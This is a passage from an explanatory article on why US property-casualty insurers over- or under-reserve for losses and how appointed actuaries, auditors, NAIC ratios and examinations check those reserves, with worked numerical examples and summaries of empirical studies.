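| 1985 | +7% | +16% | +21% |
| 1986 | +2% | −13% | −14% |
| 1987 | −1% | −19% | −15% |
| 1988 | −2% | −15% | −17% |

The reversal came in the year when the tax incentive was strongest. It was largest for malpractice, where an extra dollar was worth most, and smallest for car liability. Insurers responding to tax would produce this pattern. But malpractice claims are also much harder to predict than car claims, so almost any change in the industry's outlook would have affected them more.

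The outlook did change: insurers' costs in the "other liability" line were 166% of premiums for 1984 losses, compared with 64% for 1986 losses. After several disastrous years, insurers had good reason to reserve more cautiously. In a comment published with the chapter, Ross Davidson, an executive at the insurer USAA, also pointed to falling inflation and interest rates and to a new minimum tax that made many insurers taxpayers for the first time.

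The years after 1987 are harder to explain by tax. The tax gain from an extra dollar of reserves fell to about a cent, but insurers kept reserving too much for liability and malpractice. Bradford and Logue suggest that insurers may have had more taxable income to shelter than before the reform, or may have become more cautious for unrelated reasons. Their data cover the industry as a whole, so they can't show whether the insurers with the most tax to save changed their reserves the most.

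### An accounting rule that made tax savings less secure

A later change allowed researchers to make that kind of comparison. SSAP 101, an accounting rule that took effect in January 2012, covers tax deductions that the authorities might reject. An insurer must now assume that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will examine the deduction and know all the relevant facts, even if the IRS rarely audits companies like it. If the insurer will more likely than not owe extra tax, it must record that tax as a liability.

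In *The Effect of SSAP 101 on Loss Provisioning by Property-Casualty Insurers*, Cheng, Chow and colleagues (2018) examined 6,610 yearly observations of US insurers from 2009 to 2014. Reserves for the current year's losses averaged about 10% of assets. Allowing for other influences, these reserves fell by about 0.5% of assets after SSAP 101 took effect.

The fall was larger among insurers that the IRS was more likely to audit. It was also larger among privately held and mutual insurers (0.6% of assets) than among publicly traded ones (0.4%), which have to please investors and so have less reason to report low profits. Loss-making insurers, which had little income to shelter, reduced their reserves less.

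These differences are better evidence than the overall fall, which could have happened because claims became cheaper. But they concern the size of reserves rather than their accuracy. The version published in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance* measured reserve errors instead. According to its abstract, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *New Findings from Lingnan University in Risk Management Provides New Insights* (2021), private insurers' errors fell by 0.8% to 1.1% of assets relative to those of public insurers. Public insurers are a useful comparison because they had applied a similar rule in their reports to investors since 2007.

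The two versions differ on which insurers responded more to the rule. In the earlier one, private insurers cut their reserves more if an employee certified them, but in the published abstract, insurers with independent outside actuaries responded more. So the evidence that the rule changed reserves is stronger than the evidence about which insurers it affected most.

The size of the response is also surprising. *The Effect of SSAP 101*, slides discussing the study, notes that the 1986 reform had already weakened the effect of reserves on tax, and says it is unclear how the new rule would affect loss provisions. The published abstract puts the tax benefit that private insurers gave up at $1.79 million to $4.4 million per company per year. But an insurer that over-reserves only postpones this tax. At 3% interest, postponing $1.79 million for a year is worth about $54,000. An insurer can keep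 renewing the postponement by staying over-reserved, but the benefit is still much smaller than the published figure suggests.

### When a regulator sets the price

Some US states control the price of certain kinds of insurance, such as car liability. Past losses help justify future prices, so an insurer can use its reserve to influence the regulator. Researchers disagree about whether insurers raise or lower their reserves to do this.

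Nelson (2000) argued that insurers under-reserve because they want regulators to let them charge low prices. Grace and Leverty (2010) argued instead that regulators hold prices below the level insurers want, so insurers over-reserve to show that the permitted price is too low.

Both arguments can be right for different insurers. Suppose a regulator allows a price of 1.25 times expected claims, and the claims on a policy will cost 80. An honest insurer can charge 100. A competitor that wants to charge 95 to win customers has to estimate its claims at 76, which is 5% too low, while one that wants to charge 105 has to estimate them at 84, which is 5% too high.

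Researchers' measure of regulation can't distinguish these cases. According to Weiss and colleagues, Nelson used the share of an insurer's premiums that is subject to strict price laws, as did Grace and Leverty. A law counts as strict if, for example, the state sets the price or has to approve it in advance. This share shows how much control the regulator has, but not whether the insurer would prefer a higher or a lower price. A study's answer could therefore depend on which states, years and kinds of insurance it includes.

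Financial weakness may also confuse the results. In Weiss and colleagues' data, weak insurers did 42.5% of their business under strict price laws, compared with 37.2% for healthy insurers. Weak insurers under-reserve heavily, so unless a study fully separates the two groups, the effect of weakness could look like an effect of regulation.

Cheng and colleagues found that insurers with more price-regulated business set aside more for the current year's losses, which they see as support for Grace and Leverty. But a higher reserve isn't necessarily too high, since the regulated business may have had higher claims. Weiss and colleagues still treated the direction of the effect as an open question in 2024.

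### How executives are paid

Executives' pay can reward either a high or a low reserve. An executive who is about to sell shares benefits from high reported profits now, while one who is about to receive shares may prefer a low share price until then. *Earnings Smoothing, Executive Compensation, and Corporate Governance* (Eckles, Halek and colleagues, 2011) tested these incentives on 54 publicly traded US insurers, with a main sample of 213 yearly observations from 1992 to 2000. It measured reserve errors both as a share of assets and as a share of the later estimate of the reserve.

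| Form of pay | Incentive | Expected effect on reserve | Result, 1992–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted stock awarded (shares that executives can't sell until certain conditions are met) | A low share price can mean more shares | Higher | Higher on both measures |
| Stock options awarded | A low share price means a lower price for buying shares later | Higher | No clear effect |
| Stock options exercised | A high share price increases the gain | Lower | Lower on one measure |
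| Restricted stock already held | Depends on when the executive plans to sell | Either | Lower on one measure |
| Bonuses | Depends on how profits compare with the bonus limits | Either | Higher on both measures |

The way bonus plans work may explain the result for bonuses, which is surprising because a higher reserve lowers the profit on which the bonus depends. Suppose that a bonus starts when profit reaches 80 and stops growing at 120. At a profit of 100, executives gain from a lower reserve. At 130, they can raise the reserve to move 10 into next year and still get the full bonus. At 50, they may have no believable way to reach 80, so they lose nothing by reporting an even worse year and starting the next one with a reserve that is too high.

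Eckles and colleagues didn't know the limits for every insurer, so they divided insurers by performance instead. The link between bonuses and higher reserves was clear when performance was good or poor and weaker when it was average, as the explanation predicts.

The effects were large. When bonuses or restricted stock awards made up one more percentage point of executives' pay, reserves were higher by about 0.6% of the later estimate. The result for bonuses is unlikely to be a simple accounting effect. Accidental under-reserving could lead to larger bonuses, but that would link bonuses with low reserves, and Eckles and colleagues found that bonuses were linked with high reserves.

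A profitable year can produce both large bonuses and a tax reason to over-reserve. Eckles and colleagues adjusted for reported profit, but that figure depends on the reserve the insurer chose. In *Personal vs. Corporate Goals* (2013), Fiordelisi, Meles and colleagues criticized earlier research for not accounting for trade-offs between executives' pay and other incentives. In their study of publicly traded US insurers, stock options and tax benefits both helped predict reserve errors.

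Most of the links that Eckles and colleagues found disappeared in their data for 2001 to 2004. New US rules on financial reporting may have limited what executives could do, but this sample has only 98 observations and covers a fall in the stock market.

Other studies agree that pay matters, but not always on which form. Eckles and colleagues found no clear effect for options granted to executives, but they report that Browne, Ma and Wang (2009) found a significant link between these grants and reserve errors. They also describe a 2010 study by Eckles and Halek that linked incentive pay in general to earnings manipulation.

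Eastman compared insurers with different forms of ownership and found pay-related reserve management only in stock insurers, which belong to shareholders. This fits the idea that share-based pay creates the incentive, because mutual insurers have no shares to give their executives. But the two kinds of insurer may also differ in the customers they serve and in how closely their owners watch them. Eastman also found that individual managers' styles affect the size and accuracy of reserve errors, so not all differences between companies come from their pay schemes.

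### Keeping profits steady

Executives may also want to smooth profits by reserving too much in good years and too little in bad ones. Early studies of car liability insurance supported this idea. Weiss (1985) found reserve errors consistent with smoothing, but noted that unexpected inflation could also have caused them. Elizabeth Grace (1990) assumed that managers try to keep as much after-tax cash as possible while holding profits steady, and data from 1966 to 1979 largely fitted that assumption.

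*Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* (2014) describes the earlier evidence as not strongly supportive. It says that the usual measures of smoothing have an "ex-post problem" because they rely on information that became available only afterward.

Weiss and colleagues' 2024 study shows how this can mislead. To judge whether an insurer had a good year, they correct its profit for the reserve error that later revisions revealed, then compare the result with the profit it reported the year before. Suppose an honest insurer reports a profit of 100 every year. If this year's claims turn out to cost 10 less than expected, the reserve was 10 too high and the corrected profit is 110. If they cost 10 more, the reserve was 10 too low and the corrected profit is 90. The insurer seems to have over-reserved in a good year and under-reserved in a bad one, when the only difference was its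 luck with claims.

Investment results avoid this problem because luck with claims doesn't affect them. *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* uses them to test for smoothing in data from 1991 to 2012. For the same reason, Zhang's finding on investment income is stronger evidence of smoothing than the early studies, although tax planning could also explain it.

### Which claims get the extra reserve

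The total reserve may look the same under either motive, but the motives give insurers different reasons for putting the error in one line of business, such as car liability or malpractice, rather than another. *How do insurance companies manage reserves* (Goh, Kamiya and Lou, 2025) therefore examines each insurer's errors separately by line to tell the motives apart.

An extra dollar of reserve reduces reported profit by a dollar in any line of insurance, so an insurer that only wants steady profits has no reason to prefer one line to another. The line matters for tax because the tax authority's discount factors vary between lines and between the years in which losses occurred, as Lou explains in KeAi's *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025), the publisher's notice about the study. With the factors that Bradford and Logue used for 1987, an extra dollar of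 reserve gave a deduction of 89 cents in car liability but 69 cents in malpractice. At a tax rate of 34%, that postponed 30 cents of tax in car liability and 23 cents in malpractice. After the fresh start, an insurer seeking to postpone tax would have done better to over-reserve for car claims.

Capital rules create a different pattern, because US regulators require insurers to hold more capital against lines in which the industry's worst past results were more severe. In a simplified example, an insurer must hold 50 of capital for every 100 of malpractice reserves and 20 for every 100 of home insurance reserves. Cutting the malpractice reserve by 10 lowers the requirement by 5, while the same cut in home insurance lowers it by only 2, so an insurer that needs to look better capitalized has more reason to under-reserve for malpractice. The capital required per unit of reserves doesn't vary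 with the year of the loss, so this motive should lead to differences in under-reserving between lines but not between loss years.

Goh and colleagues found that tax and capital incentives affected both the size of insurers' errors and how the errors were spread across lines of business. Bad luck could easily make an insurer's total reserve too low, but it is less likely to concentrate the errors in the lines where that insurer had most to gain. The method is less informative about profit smoothing, for which Goh and colleagues predicted no such pattern. Errors spread without regard to tax or capital could come from an insurer that smooths its profits or from one that guessed wrong.

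## How do actuaries, auditors and regulators check a reserve?

Managers who want to bias a reserve have to get it past an actuary, an auditor and a state regulator. Suppose an insurer that opened in 2023 carries a reserve of 80 at the end of 2025. Nobody can know yet what its remaining claims will cost. The people who check the figure can make their own estimate, test the records the insurer used for its estimate, or wait to see how the insurer revises it.

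### A second estimate

The most direct check is to estimate the reserve again from the insurer's payment records. Actuaries often use the chain-ladder method, which assumes that payments on recent losses will grow in the same proportions as payments on older losses did. This is everything the insurer has paid so far:

| Year of losses | Paid by end of first year | Paid by end of second year | Paid by end of third year |
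|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2024 | 110 | 165 | |
| 2025 | 120 | | |

Payments on the 2023 and 2024 losses grew from 210 to 315 in their second year, a factor of 1.5. Payments on the 2023 losses then grew from 150 to 165, a factor of 1.1. If the insurer has nothing left to pay after the third year, the 2024 losses will cost 165 × 1.1 = 181.5, of which 16.5 is still unpaid, and the 2025 losses will cost 120 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 198, of which 78 is unpaid. The unpaid total is 94.5, so the carried reserve of 80 is 14.5 short.

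An actuary can work this out within weeks of the year-end, long before the claims are settled. But the method assumes that the payment records are right and that the insurer still pays claims at its usual speed.

Suppose the claims department fell behind in 2025 and paid only 100 on that year's losses instead of 120. The losses will still cost 198, so the insurer now owes more. But the chain-ladder method produces a lower estimate of what it owes, because it multiplies the smaller payment by the same factors.

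| | Usual speed | Slower payments |
|---|---|---|
| Paid on 2025 losses | 120 | 100 |
| Estimated total cost of 2025 losses | 198 | 165 |
| Estimated unpaid amount, all years | 94.5 | 81.5 |
| True unpaid amount, all years | 94.5 | 114.5 |
| Apparent shortfall in a reserve of 80 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| True shortfall | 14.5 | 34.5 |

The slowdown makes the reserve look almost adequate when it is much further from adequate than before. An innocent cause, such as a staff shortage or a new computer system, would have the same effect on the estimate.

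Claim counts can reveal the problem. If the insurer usually closes 60% of a year's reported claims by year-end but closed only 50% in 2025, its payments are probably running late. The actuary can scale the payments up from 100 to 120 (100 × 60/50) to match the usual rate, which brings the estimated total cost back to 198. This works if the claims left open are about as large as the ones closed. If the staff put off the largest claims, the correction will be too small.

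Actuaries also look at case estimates, which are the claims staff's estimates of what the insurer still has to pay on each reported claim. When the insurer delays a payment, the claim stays open and keeps its case estimate, so the sum of payments and case estimates hardly changes. Suppose this sum usually grows by a factor of 1.2 between the end of the first year and the last payment. At the usual speed, the insurer would have paid 120 and held case estimates of 45. After the slowdown, it has paid 100 and holds 65. The sum is 165 in both cases, so the estimate of total losses is 165 × 1.2 = 198. The estimate from payments alone was also 165, well below 198, which gives the actuary a good reason to ask the claims department what happened.

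Managers could defeat this test by having the staff lower their case estimates. If the total fell from 65 to 37.5, both methods would give 165. An actuary should notice that the average case estimate per open claim was 42% lower, but the insurer could argue that this year's open claims are smaller.

### The actuary's formal opinion

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators set common standards, adopted optional guidelines for opinions on insurers' reserves in 1981. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Study of Insurance Company Insolvencies from 1969-87* (1990) recounts that even a company officer could sign one after certifying their own competence. For accounts from 1990 onward, the NAIC made the opinion mandatory, with limited exemptions, and required a qualified actuary to give it.

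Under the NAIC's *2025 P&C Statement of Actuarial Opinion Instructions* (2025), the insurer's board chooses the appointed actuary, who can be an employee or an outside consultant, so the insurer picks and pays the person who checks its reserve. To make it harder to dismiss an actuary for an unwelcome estimate, the instructions require the insurer to notify its regulator within five business days of replacing the actuary. The insurer must then report any disagreements with the former actuary about the opinion during the previous 24 months, including those resolved to the actuary's satisfaction. The former actuary states in writing whether the insurer's account is right, and the regulator receives both letters.

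The actuary can accept a carried reserve that differs from their own estimate, as long as it falls within a range of reasonable estimates. In the example, the factor of 1.1 comes from a single year of losses, so an actuary might consider slightly lower and higher factors just as reasonable.

| Growth factor in third year | Unpaid on 2024 losses | Unpaid on 2025 losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 8.25 | 69 | 77.25 |
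| 1.10 | 16.5 | 78 | 94.5 |
| 1.15 | 24.75 | 87 | 111.75 |

If the actuary's range runs from 77.25 to 111.75, the insurer's 80 passes. The instructions provide for five kinds of opinion:

| Opinion | When the actuary gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The reserve is within the range | A reserve of 80 |
| Inadequate | The reserve is below the range; the actuary discloses the minimum | A reserve of 70, with a minimum of 77.25 |
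| Excessive | The reserve is above the range; the actuary discloses the maximum | A reserve of 120, with a maximum of 111.75 |
| Qualified | The actuary can't reasonably estimate certain items, or can't give an opinion on them | Everything is reasonable except a group of pollution claims |
| No opinion | The data or analyses are too poor to support a conclusion | The 2024 payment records are missing |

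The opinion can therefore expose a reserve that no reasonable actuary would support, but it can't stop managers from choosing a figure near the bottom of the range every year. Managers have the most freedom where claims are hardest to predict, because the range is widest there.

The public opinion does include one clue, because the actuary must name an amount that would be a material shortfall for this insurer and state whether significant risks could lead to one. According to the NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2026), the answer should probably be yes if the carried reserve plus that amount is still within the range. With a material amount of 15, this test would call for a warning at a reserve of 80, since 95 is well inside the range, but not at a reserve of 100. But the actuary also chooses the material amount, and with an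 amount of 35 the test would no longer call for a warning at 80.

### The data behind the opinion

The actuary relies on figures that someone at the insurer prepared, and must name that person in the opinion. The actuary checks these figures for reasonableness and consistency and compares them with Schedule P. The NAIC's *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025) tightened this comparison in response to regulators' concerns. The actuary must compare Schedule P with the data that went into the analysis, not just the data the insurer supplied, to show that the work "neither created nor destroyed" any data. *March 2026 NAIC Related Activity* (2026), an update from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, lists the change as adopted for year-end 2026.

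The comparison can reveal a lost file or a copying mistake, but it can't show that the payments are real or that the insurer dated them correctly, because the insurer produces both sets of figures.

The same NAIC proposal responded to a revision of the professional standard for these opinions, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024). An actuary who uses someone else's analysis for a material part of the reserve now has to state how much of the reserve it covers, whether they reviewed it, and what they concluded. These details go into the Actuarial Report, a longer confidential document that supports the opinion.

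If the actuary later learns that the data were factually wrong and that correct data would have materially changed the opinion, they must inform the board within five business days. This duty lasts until the end of the year in which they gave the opinion. A reserve that turns out too low because claims cost more than expected is not an error under this rule.

### What only regulators see

The actuary's public opinion states whether the reserve is reasonable but not where it lies within the actuary's range. The Actuarial Opinion Summary compares the carried reserve with that range, the actuary's best estimate, or both. The insurer files it with its home state by March 15, according to BattleActs' *Odomirok.16 17 SAO*, a study guide for actuarial exams. The summary is confidential, the insurer does not send it to the NAIC, and some states have not passed the law that requires it.

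For the insurer in the example, the summary would show a best estimate of 94.5 beside a carried reserve of 80. A regulator who sees a similar gap every year has evidence that management consistently chooses to carry less than the best estimate, even if every opinion was "reasonable". Researchers can't make this comparison from Schedule P.

The summary must also explain why the insurer has been raising its old estimates if the increases came to more than 5% of surplus in at least three of the past five years. With a surplus of 60, a year counts if the increase was more than 3.

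Repeated increases suggest bias rather than bad luck. If the years are independent, an honest insurer with a one-in-five chance of such an increase each year will meet the condition about 6% of the time. An insurer that under-reserves enough to raise the yearly chance to three in five will meet it 68% of the time. In practice, an insurer's errors in successive years are related, so honest insurers will have to explain themselves more than 6% of the time. The rule is also slow, because it takes at least three years of increases to trigger it.

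Regulators want these explanations to compare the change in the carried reserve with the change in the actuary's estimate. If the actuary estimated 94.5 from the start and only the insurer's figure rose from 80, management had overruled the higher estimate. If the actuary also started near 80, both misjudged the claims. This comparison doesn't fully establish motive, because managers may have sincerely disagreed with the actuary, or the actuary may have lowered the estimate to suit them.

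### What the auditor adds

An independent accounting firm audits the insurer's annual accounts, and most states require its report by June 1. The auditor can examine the records that the actuary takes on trust, for example by comparing a sample of recorded payments with bank records and claim files. This can reveal payments that were invented or misdated, and claims missing from the actuary's data.

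However, the NAIC's guidance points out that auditors generally test the current year's payments, while actuaries use the running total from all years. The insurer in the example has paid 450 since it opened, but only 190 of that in 2025. An audit of the 2025 payments does not test the other 260, which is left to earlier audits.

An old error can still distort the current estimate. Suppose the insurer made a payment of 10 in 2024 but recorded it in 2023. The first figure in the payment table should then be 90 instead of 100, the first growth factor 1.575 instead of 1.5, and the unpaid amount 104.4 instead of 94.5. The insurer's total payments and all its records for 2025 would still be correct.

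The auditor also has to judge the reserve itself. Two US standards cover this work. Auditors of companies with publicly traded securities follow AS 2501, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. For other audits, including those of an insurer's regulatory accounts, they follow Statement on Auditing Standards No. 143, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Both allow the auditor to use one or more of three approaches:

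- **Test management's method.** The auditor checks the data, the calculations and the assumptions behind the 80.
- **Make an independent estimate.** The auditor's own actuaries repeat the analysis, perhaps with the chain-ladder method, and compare the result with the 80.
- **Look at later events.** The auditor compares the reserve with what the insurer has paid since the year-end.

An auditor can use later events to check much of a reserve for storm damage to houses, because most of the bills arrive within months. For liability claims that take ten years to resolve, a few months of payments are weak evidence of the total cost, so the auditor relies more on the other two approaches.

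Auditors generally accept a reserve that falls within their own range. Suppose that range also runs from 77.25 to 111.75. If the insurer carries 70, the auditor treats the reserve as misstated by at least 7.25, the distance to the nearest end of the range, rather than 24.5, the distance to the middle. The auditor does not treat a reserve of 80 as misstated, even if the insurer picks a figure this low every year.

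US audit standards address this partly by requiring auditors to look for bias. The auditor compares past estimates with their outcomes and considers whether the company's estimates, though individually reasonable, all lean in the direction that suits management. An insurer that has been near the bottom of the range for years should face harder questions. But the auditor has to judge past estimates by what management could have known at the time, so the auditor also has trouble separating bias from luck. The insurer also hires and pays the auditor, as it does the actuary.

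### The regulator's ratios

State regulators receive accounts from far more insurers than they can study in detail, so analysts start with checks that mostly test whether the documents are complete and consistent. The NAIC's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion Worksheet* (2026) has them confirm that the board appointed a qualified actuary, that the amounts in the opinion match the accounts, and that the actuary made the required comments. If the actuary's opinion is that the reserve is "inadequate", the analyst also works out how the shortfall would affect the insurer's surplus.

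Next come the IRIS ratios, of which there are now 13, one more than in the studies described earlier. The NAIC's *Insurance Regulatory Information System (IRIS) Ratios Manual* (2024) gives these limits for the three that concern reserves:

| Ratio | What it measures | Unusual at |
|---|---|---|
| One-year reserve development | Increase over the past year in the estimate for claims covered by last year's reserve, divided by surplus a year ago | 20% or more |
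| Two-year reserve development | The same increase over two years, divided by surplus two years ago | 20% or more |
| Estimated current reserve deficiency | Estimated shortfall in the current reserve, divided by current surplus | 25% or more |

(A positive ratio means the insurer reserved too little, so the sign is the opposite of the one researchers use for reserve errors.)

These limits still applied to the 2025 accounts. The NAIC's *Industry Means and Median* (2025) covers 2,647 property and casualty insurers and reports a median of −1% for the one-year ratio and −2% for the two-year ratio, excluding zeros and extreme default values. The typical insurer had therefore reserved slightly too much, and a result of 20% is far above the median.

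Suppose the insurer with the reserve of 80 reported a surplus of 60 at the end of 2025. How quickly the insurer admits the shortfall of 14.5 determines whether the one-year ratio shows it.

| | Admits 14.5 in 2026 | Admits 8 in 2026 and 6.5 in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year ratio in the 2026 accounts | 24% | 13% |
| Two-year ratio in the 2027 accounts | 24% | 24% |

Admitting the shortfall in two steps keeps the insurer within the usual range for another year. The regulator then doesn't see an unusual ratio until early 2028, more than two years after the insurer first carried the low reserve. With a surplus of 100, neither ratio would become unusual. The low reserve also lowers the ratio by inflating the surplus in the denominator. Ignoring tax, the true surplus was 45.5, and the shortfall was 32% of that.

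The manual tells analysts to look for such patterns. If an insurer keeps raising its old estimates, or its two-year ratio is consistently worse than its one-year ratio, it may be understating its reserves on purpose. A sharp fall in the one-year ratio, normally an improvement, may also mean that the insurer has started to understate its current reserve.

The third ratio doesn't have to wait for revisions to the current reserve. It estimates the reserve the insurer should have from what its last two reserves turned out to need:

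required reserve = average of (revised reserve ÷ premiums) over the last two years × current premiums

Suppose an insurer has revised its reserves from the last two years, and they now equal 45% and 49% of those years' premiums. The average is 47%, so with current premiums of 200 it should reserve 94. If it carries 80 and has a surplus of 60, the estimated shortfall is 14, or 23% of surplus, just inside the usual range. But the insurer made those revisions itself, and if it is still understating the earlier reserves, the formula will understate what it needs now.

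According to the manual, a large increase in premiums can make this ratio overstate a shortfall. Accident Insurance Company's net premiums roughly tripled in 2025, and the formula put its reserve deficiency at 229% of surplus, while its one-year and two-year ratios were 16% and 17%, both within the usual range. An analyst can't simply dismiss the 229% result, though, because fast growth is also a common reason for misjudging claims.

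When any of the three ratios is unusual, the appointed actuary must explain in the public actuarial opinion what happened at the company to cause it. The NAIC doesn't accept "adverse development" or "reserve strengthening" as an explanation, since those phrases only mean that the insurer raised its estimate.

All these ratios come from the insurer's own accounts, and the manual says they can't be used to identify a misstatement in those accounts. It also warns regulators not to base important decisions, such as licensing, on the ratios without further analysis.

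### On-site examinations

According to the manual, regulators may need to examine the insurer on site to resolve serious doubts about a reserve. States generally examine each insurer at least once every five years, and sooner if they are worried. Examiners can open claim files, interview the claims staff and have their own actuaries estimate the reserve. They could ask why the insurer closed fewer claims in 2025 and read the files on the claims it left open.

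Regulators don't always make their own estimate of the reserve. According to the NAIC's guidance, they should be able to rely on the Actuarial Report instead, which makes the examination faster and may save the insurer money. When they rely on it, the examination is only as independent as the appointed actuary's work. This is partly why another actuary has to be able to follow the report's analysis from the raw data to the conclusions, and why it isn't enough to note that an assumption reflects "actuarial judgment".

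The insurer must keep the report and its working papers for seven years. An examiner in 2029 can therefore compare the 80 that management carried at the end of 2025 with the actuary's estimate of 94.5 and the amount the insurer has since paid.

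## Do those checks reduce the bias?

These checks probably reduce under-reserving by weak insurers, at least when the people who check the reserve don't depend on management or have money of their own at stake. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because insurers usually choose their own auditors and actuaries. Checks also fail when managers keep data from the actuary, as at Independent Insurance in the UK, or adjust the actuary's figure afterwards, as at AmTrust in the US.

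### Large audit firms

*Errors in accounting estimates and their relation to audit firm type* (Petroni and Beasley, 1996) compared insurers audited by the Big Eight, then the largest accounting firms, with insurers that used other auditors. According to Eastman, it found no difference in the accuracy of their reserves. One might have expected the Big Eight's clients to report more accurate reserves, because large firms have a reputation to protect and more to lose in a lawsuit.

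They measured accuracy by the size of the error and ignored its direction, which can hide a difference in bias. Suppose two insurers with small auditors have errors of −6% and −2% of assets, and two with large auditors have errors of −4% and +4%. The average size is 4% in both pairs, but the insurers with small auditors under-reserved by 4% on average, while those with large auditors showed no bias on average.

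In *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management*, Gaver and Paterson (2001) studied the direction of bias in the reserves that 465 insurers set in 1993, when mergers had reduced the Big Eight accounting firms to six. Under-reserving by weak insurers was "essentially eliminated" when both the auditor and the actuary came from Big Six firms. Actuaries from elsewhere, such as consulting firms, had less effect, even alongside a Big Six auditor.

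Gaver and Paterson suspect that the risk of lawsuits contributes to this difference. If an insurer fails, people who relied on its accounts may sue the auditor. An actuary at an accounting firm is more aware of that risk than one at a consulting firm, and so may insist on a higher reserve. Expertise alone would not explain the difference, since consulting actuaries also specialize in reserves.

*The influence of large clients on office-level auditor oversight* (Gaver and Paterson, 2007) studied 562 insurers and found that weak ones under-reserved less when they were important to the auditor's local office. If auditors were more lenient with clients whose fees they depend on, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps the clients that pay the most would also hurt the office most if they failed. However, both studies used reserves from 1993, so their results are not independent evidence, and neither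 shows whether the pattern held in other years.

### Employed and outside actuaries

An actuary who works for the insurer knows its claims better than an outsider does, but also depends on its managers for pay and promotion. Either the knowledge or the dependence could matter more. In Weiss and colleagues' data for 1999 to 2010, an employee certified the reserve in 28% of the yearly observations. The share was 52% for listed insurers, 17% for mutuals and 9% for privately held companies. Large insurers use employees more often, so employees certify about 60% of US reserves by value.

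To compare similar insurers, Weiss and colleagues estimated how likely each insurer was to use an employed actuary, given its size, growth, type of business and other characteristics. They then paired each insurer that used one with an insurer that was about as likely to do so but had hired an outside actuary. This gave them 1,411 pairs.

Among weak insurers without a stock market listing, those with an employed actuary set reserves lower by 3.0% of assets. For a company with a surplus of 15% of assets, that is a fifth of the surplus. Among healthy unlisted insurers, the difference was only 0.3%. One would expect this pattern if managers pressured employed actuaries mainly when the company was in trouble.

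Auditing guidance from 1992 requires an additional outside review when an employed actuary certifies the reserve, so the 3.0% difference is what remained after that review.

### Why the difference disappears in listed companies

For weak insurers listed on the stock market, the difference between employed and outside actuaries was +0.5% of assets, too small to distinguish from zero. Weiss and colleagues think investors watch these companies closely enough to make up for an employed actuary's lack of independence.

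The table below, derived from their regression results, compares weak insurers in the matched sample before 2002, when a new financial reporting law changed the rules for listed companies. Each figure is the reserve error relative to that of a weak mutual insurer with an outside actuary, as a percentage of assets.

| Ownership | Outside actuary | Employed actuary |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual | 0 | −3.0 |
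| Privately held | −6.5 | −9.5 |
| Listed | −4.0 | −3.5 |

Listed insurers with employed actuaries did no better than mutuals with employed actuaries. The difference between employed and outside actuaries disappeared among listed insurers because those with outside actuaries also had low reserves. If investors' scrutiny were the explanation, we would expect it to raise reserves at listed insurers with either kind of actuary.

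There are other possible explanations. Managers of listed companies often own shares, so they may push for a low reserve even with an outside actuary, who may be unable to stop them. Listed insurers also normally employ their actuaries, so we can infer little about their managers from that choice. It is unusual for a privately held insurer to do the same, and one that does may have chosen an employee because employees are easier to influence.

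Weiss and colleagues point out that mutuals may simply be more cautious because they have few ways to raise new capital. That caution would make every other insurer in the table look worse by comparison. The result also depends on the matching. In the full sample, employed actuaries were associated with reserves that were lower by 1.7% of assets at weak unlisted insurers and by 1.0% at weak listed ones, a smaller gap between the two groups than in the matched sample.

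### Actuaries who are also managers

Some employed actuaries are also company officers. They take part in management decisions, and more of their pay usually depends on profits. *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* (Kamiya and Milidonis, 2018) compared them with employed actuaries who are not officers, using reserves from 2007 to 2009 and the revisions made five years later.

On the study's scale, the average error was +1.02 for officers and +2.19 for the other employees. Both groups over-reserved on average, as the industry did in those years. But fewer of the officers' errors were zero and more were negative, so their average was lower partly because they under-reserved more often.

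Kamiya and Milidonis found that the difference between the two groups was related to incentives to postpone tax and manage earnings. They conclude that officers' interests as managers outweigh their independence as actuaries. The relationship to incentives is more informative than the averages, in which opposite biases can cancel out.

### No difference in Canada

*Loss Reserves and the Employment Status of the Appointed Actuary* (Kelly, Kleffner and Li, 2012) studied Canadian insurers from 1995 to 2010. It found no systematic difference between employed and outside actuaries in the size or direction of reserve errors. It also found that Canadian reserves were fairly unbiased in general, which leaves little for an independent actuary to correct.

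The method could be part of the reason. When Weiss and colleagues put weak and healthy US insurers into one regression, they found that employed actuaries had no effect. An effect appeared only when they separated the two groups. A study that pools them can therefore miss an effect that occurs mostly among weak insurers.

Canada's rules may also protect employed actuaries better. OSFI's *Appointed Actuary* (2023), a guideline from the federal insurance regulator, calls for another actuary to review the appointed actuary's work at least every three years and to send the full report to the regulator. A chief executive or chief financial officer can't serve as appointed actuary without the regulator's permission. An actuary who resigns or is dismissed must explain the circumstances in writing to the regulator and the board, and a successor has to ask for that statement before accepting the job.

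In such a system, a colleague outside the company will see an employed actuary's unreasonable assumptions, and a regulator will hear if the actuary is dismissed. But the guideline dates from 2023, and the study covers earlier years, when the rules may have been different. Nobody has tested whether these rules explain the result.

### Insurers choose who checks them

All these comparisons have the same weakness. An insurer that intends to under-reserve has a reason to avoid a strict actuary or auditor, so strict checkers may end up with honest clients and appear to have made them honest.

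Suppose that 50 of 100 weak insurers understate their reserves by 10% of assets and the other 50 report accurately. Suppose also that 40 of the accurate insurers hire outside actuaries, but only 10 of the insurers that understate do, and that no actuary changes a reserve.

| | Outside actuary | Employed actuary |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate insurers | 40 | 10 |
| Insurers that understate by 10% | 10 | 40 |
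| Average error | −2% | −8% |

Outside actuaries seem to reduce under-reserving by six percentage points, although they had no effect at all.

Matching helps only with characteristics that appear in the data, such as size and growth, and not with managers' intentions. In Weiss and colleagues' study, matching raised the estimated effect for weak unlisted insurers from 1.7% to 3.0% of assets, so differences in the recorded characteristics don't seem to have produced the effect, though differences in managers' intentions still could have. Weiss and colleagues also matched insurers before separating the weak from the healthy, which broke up some of the pairs.

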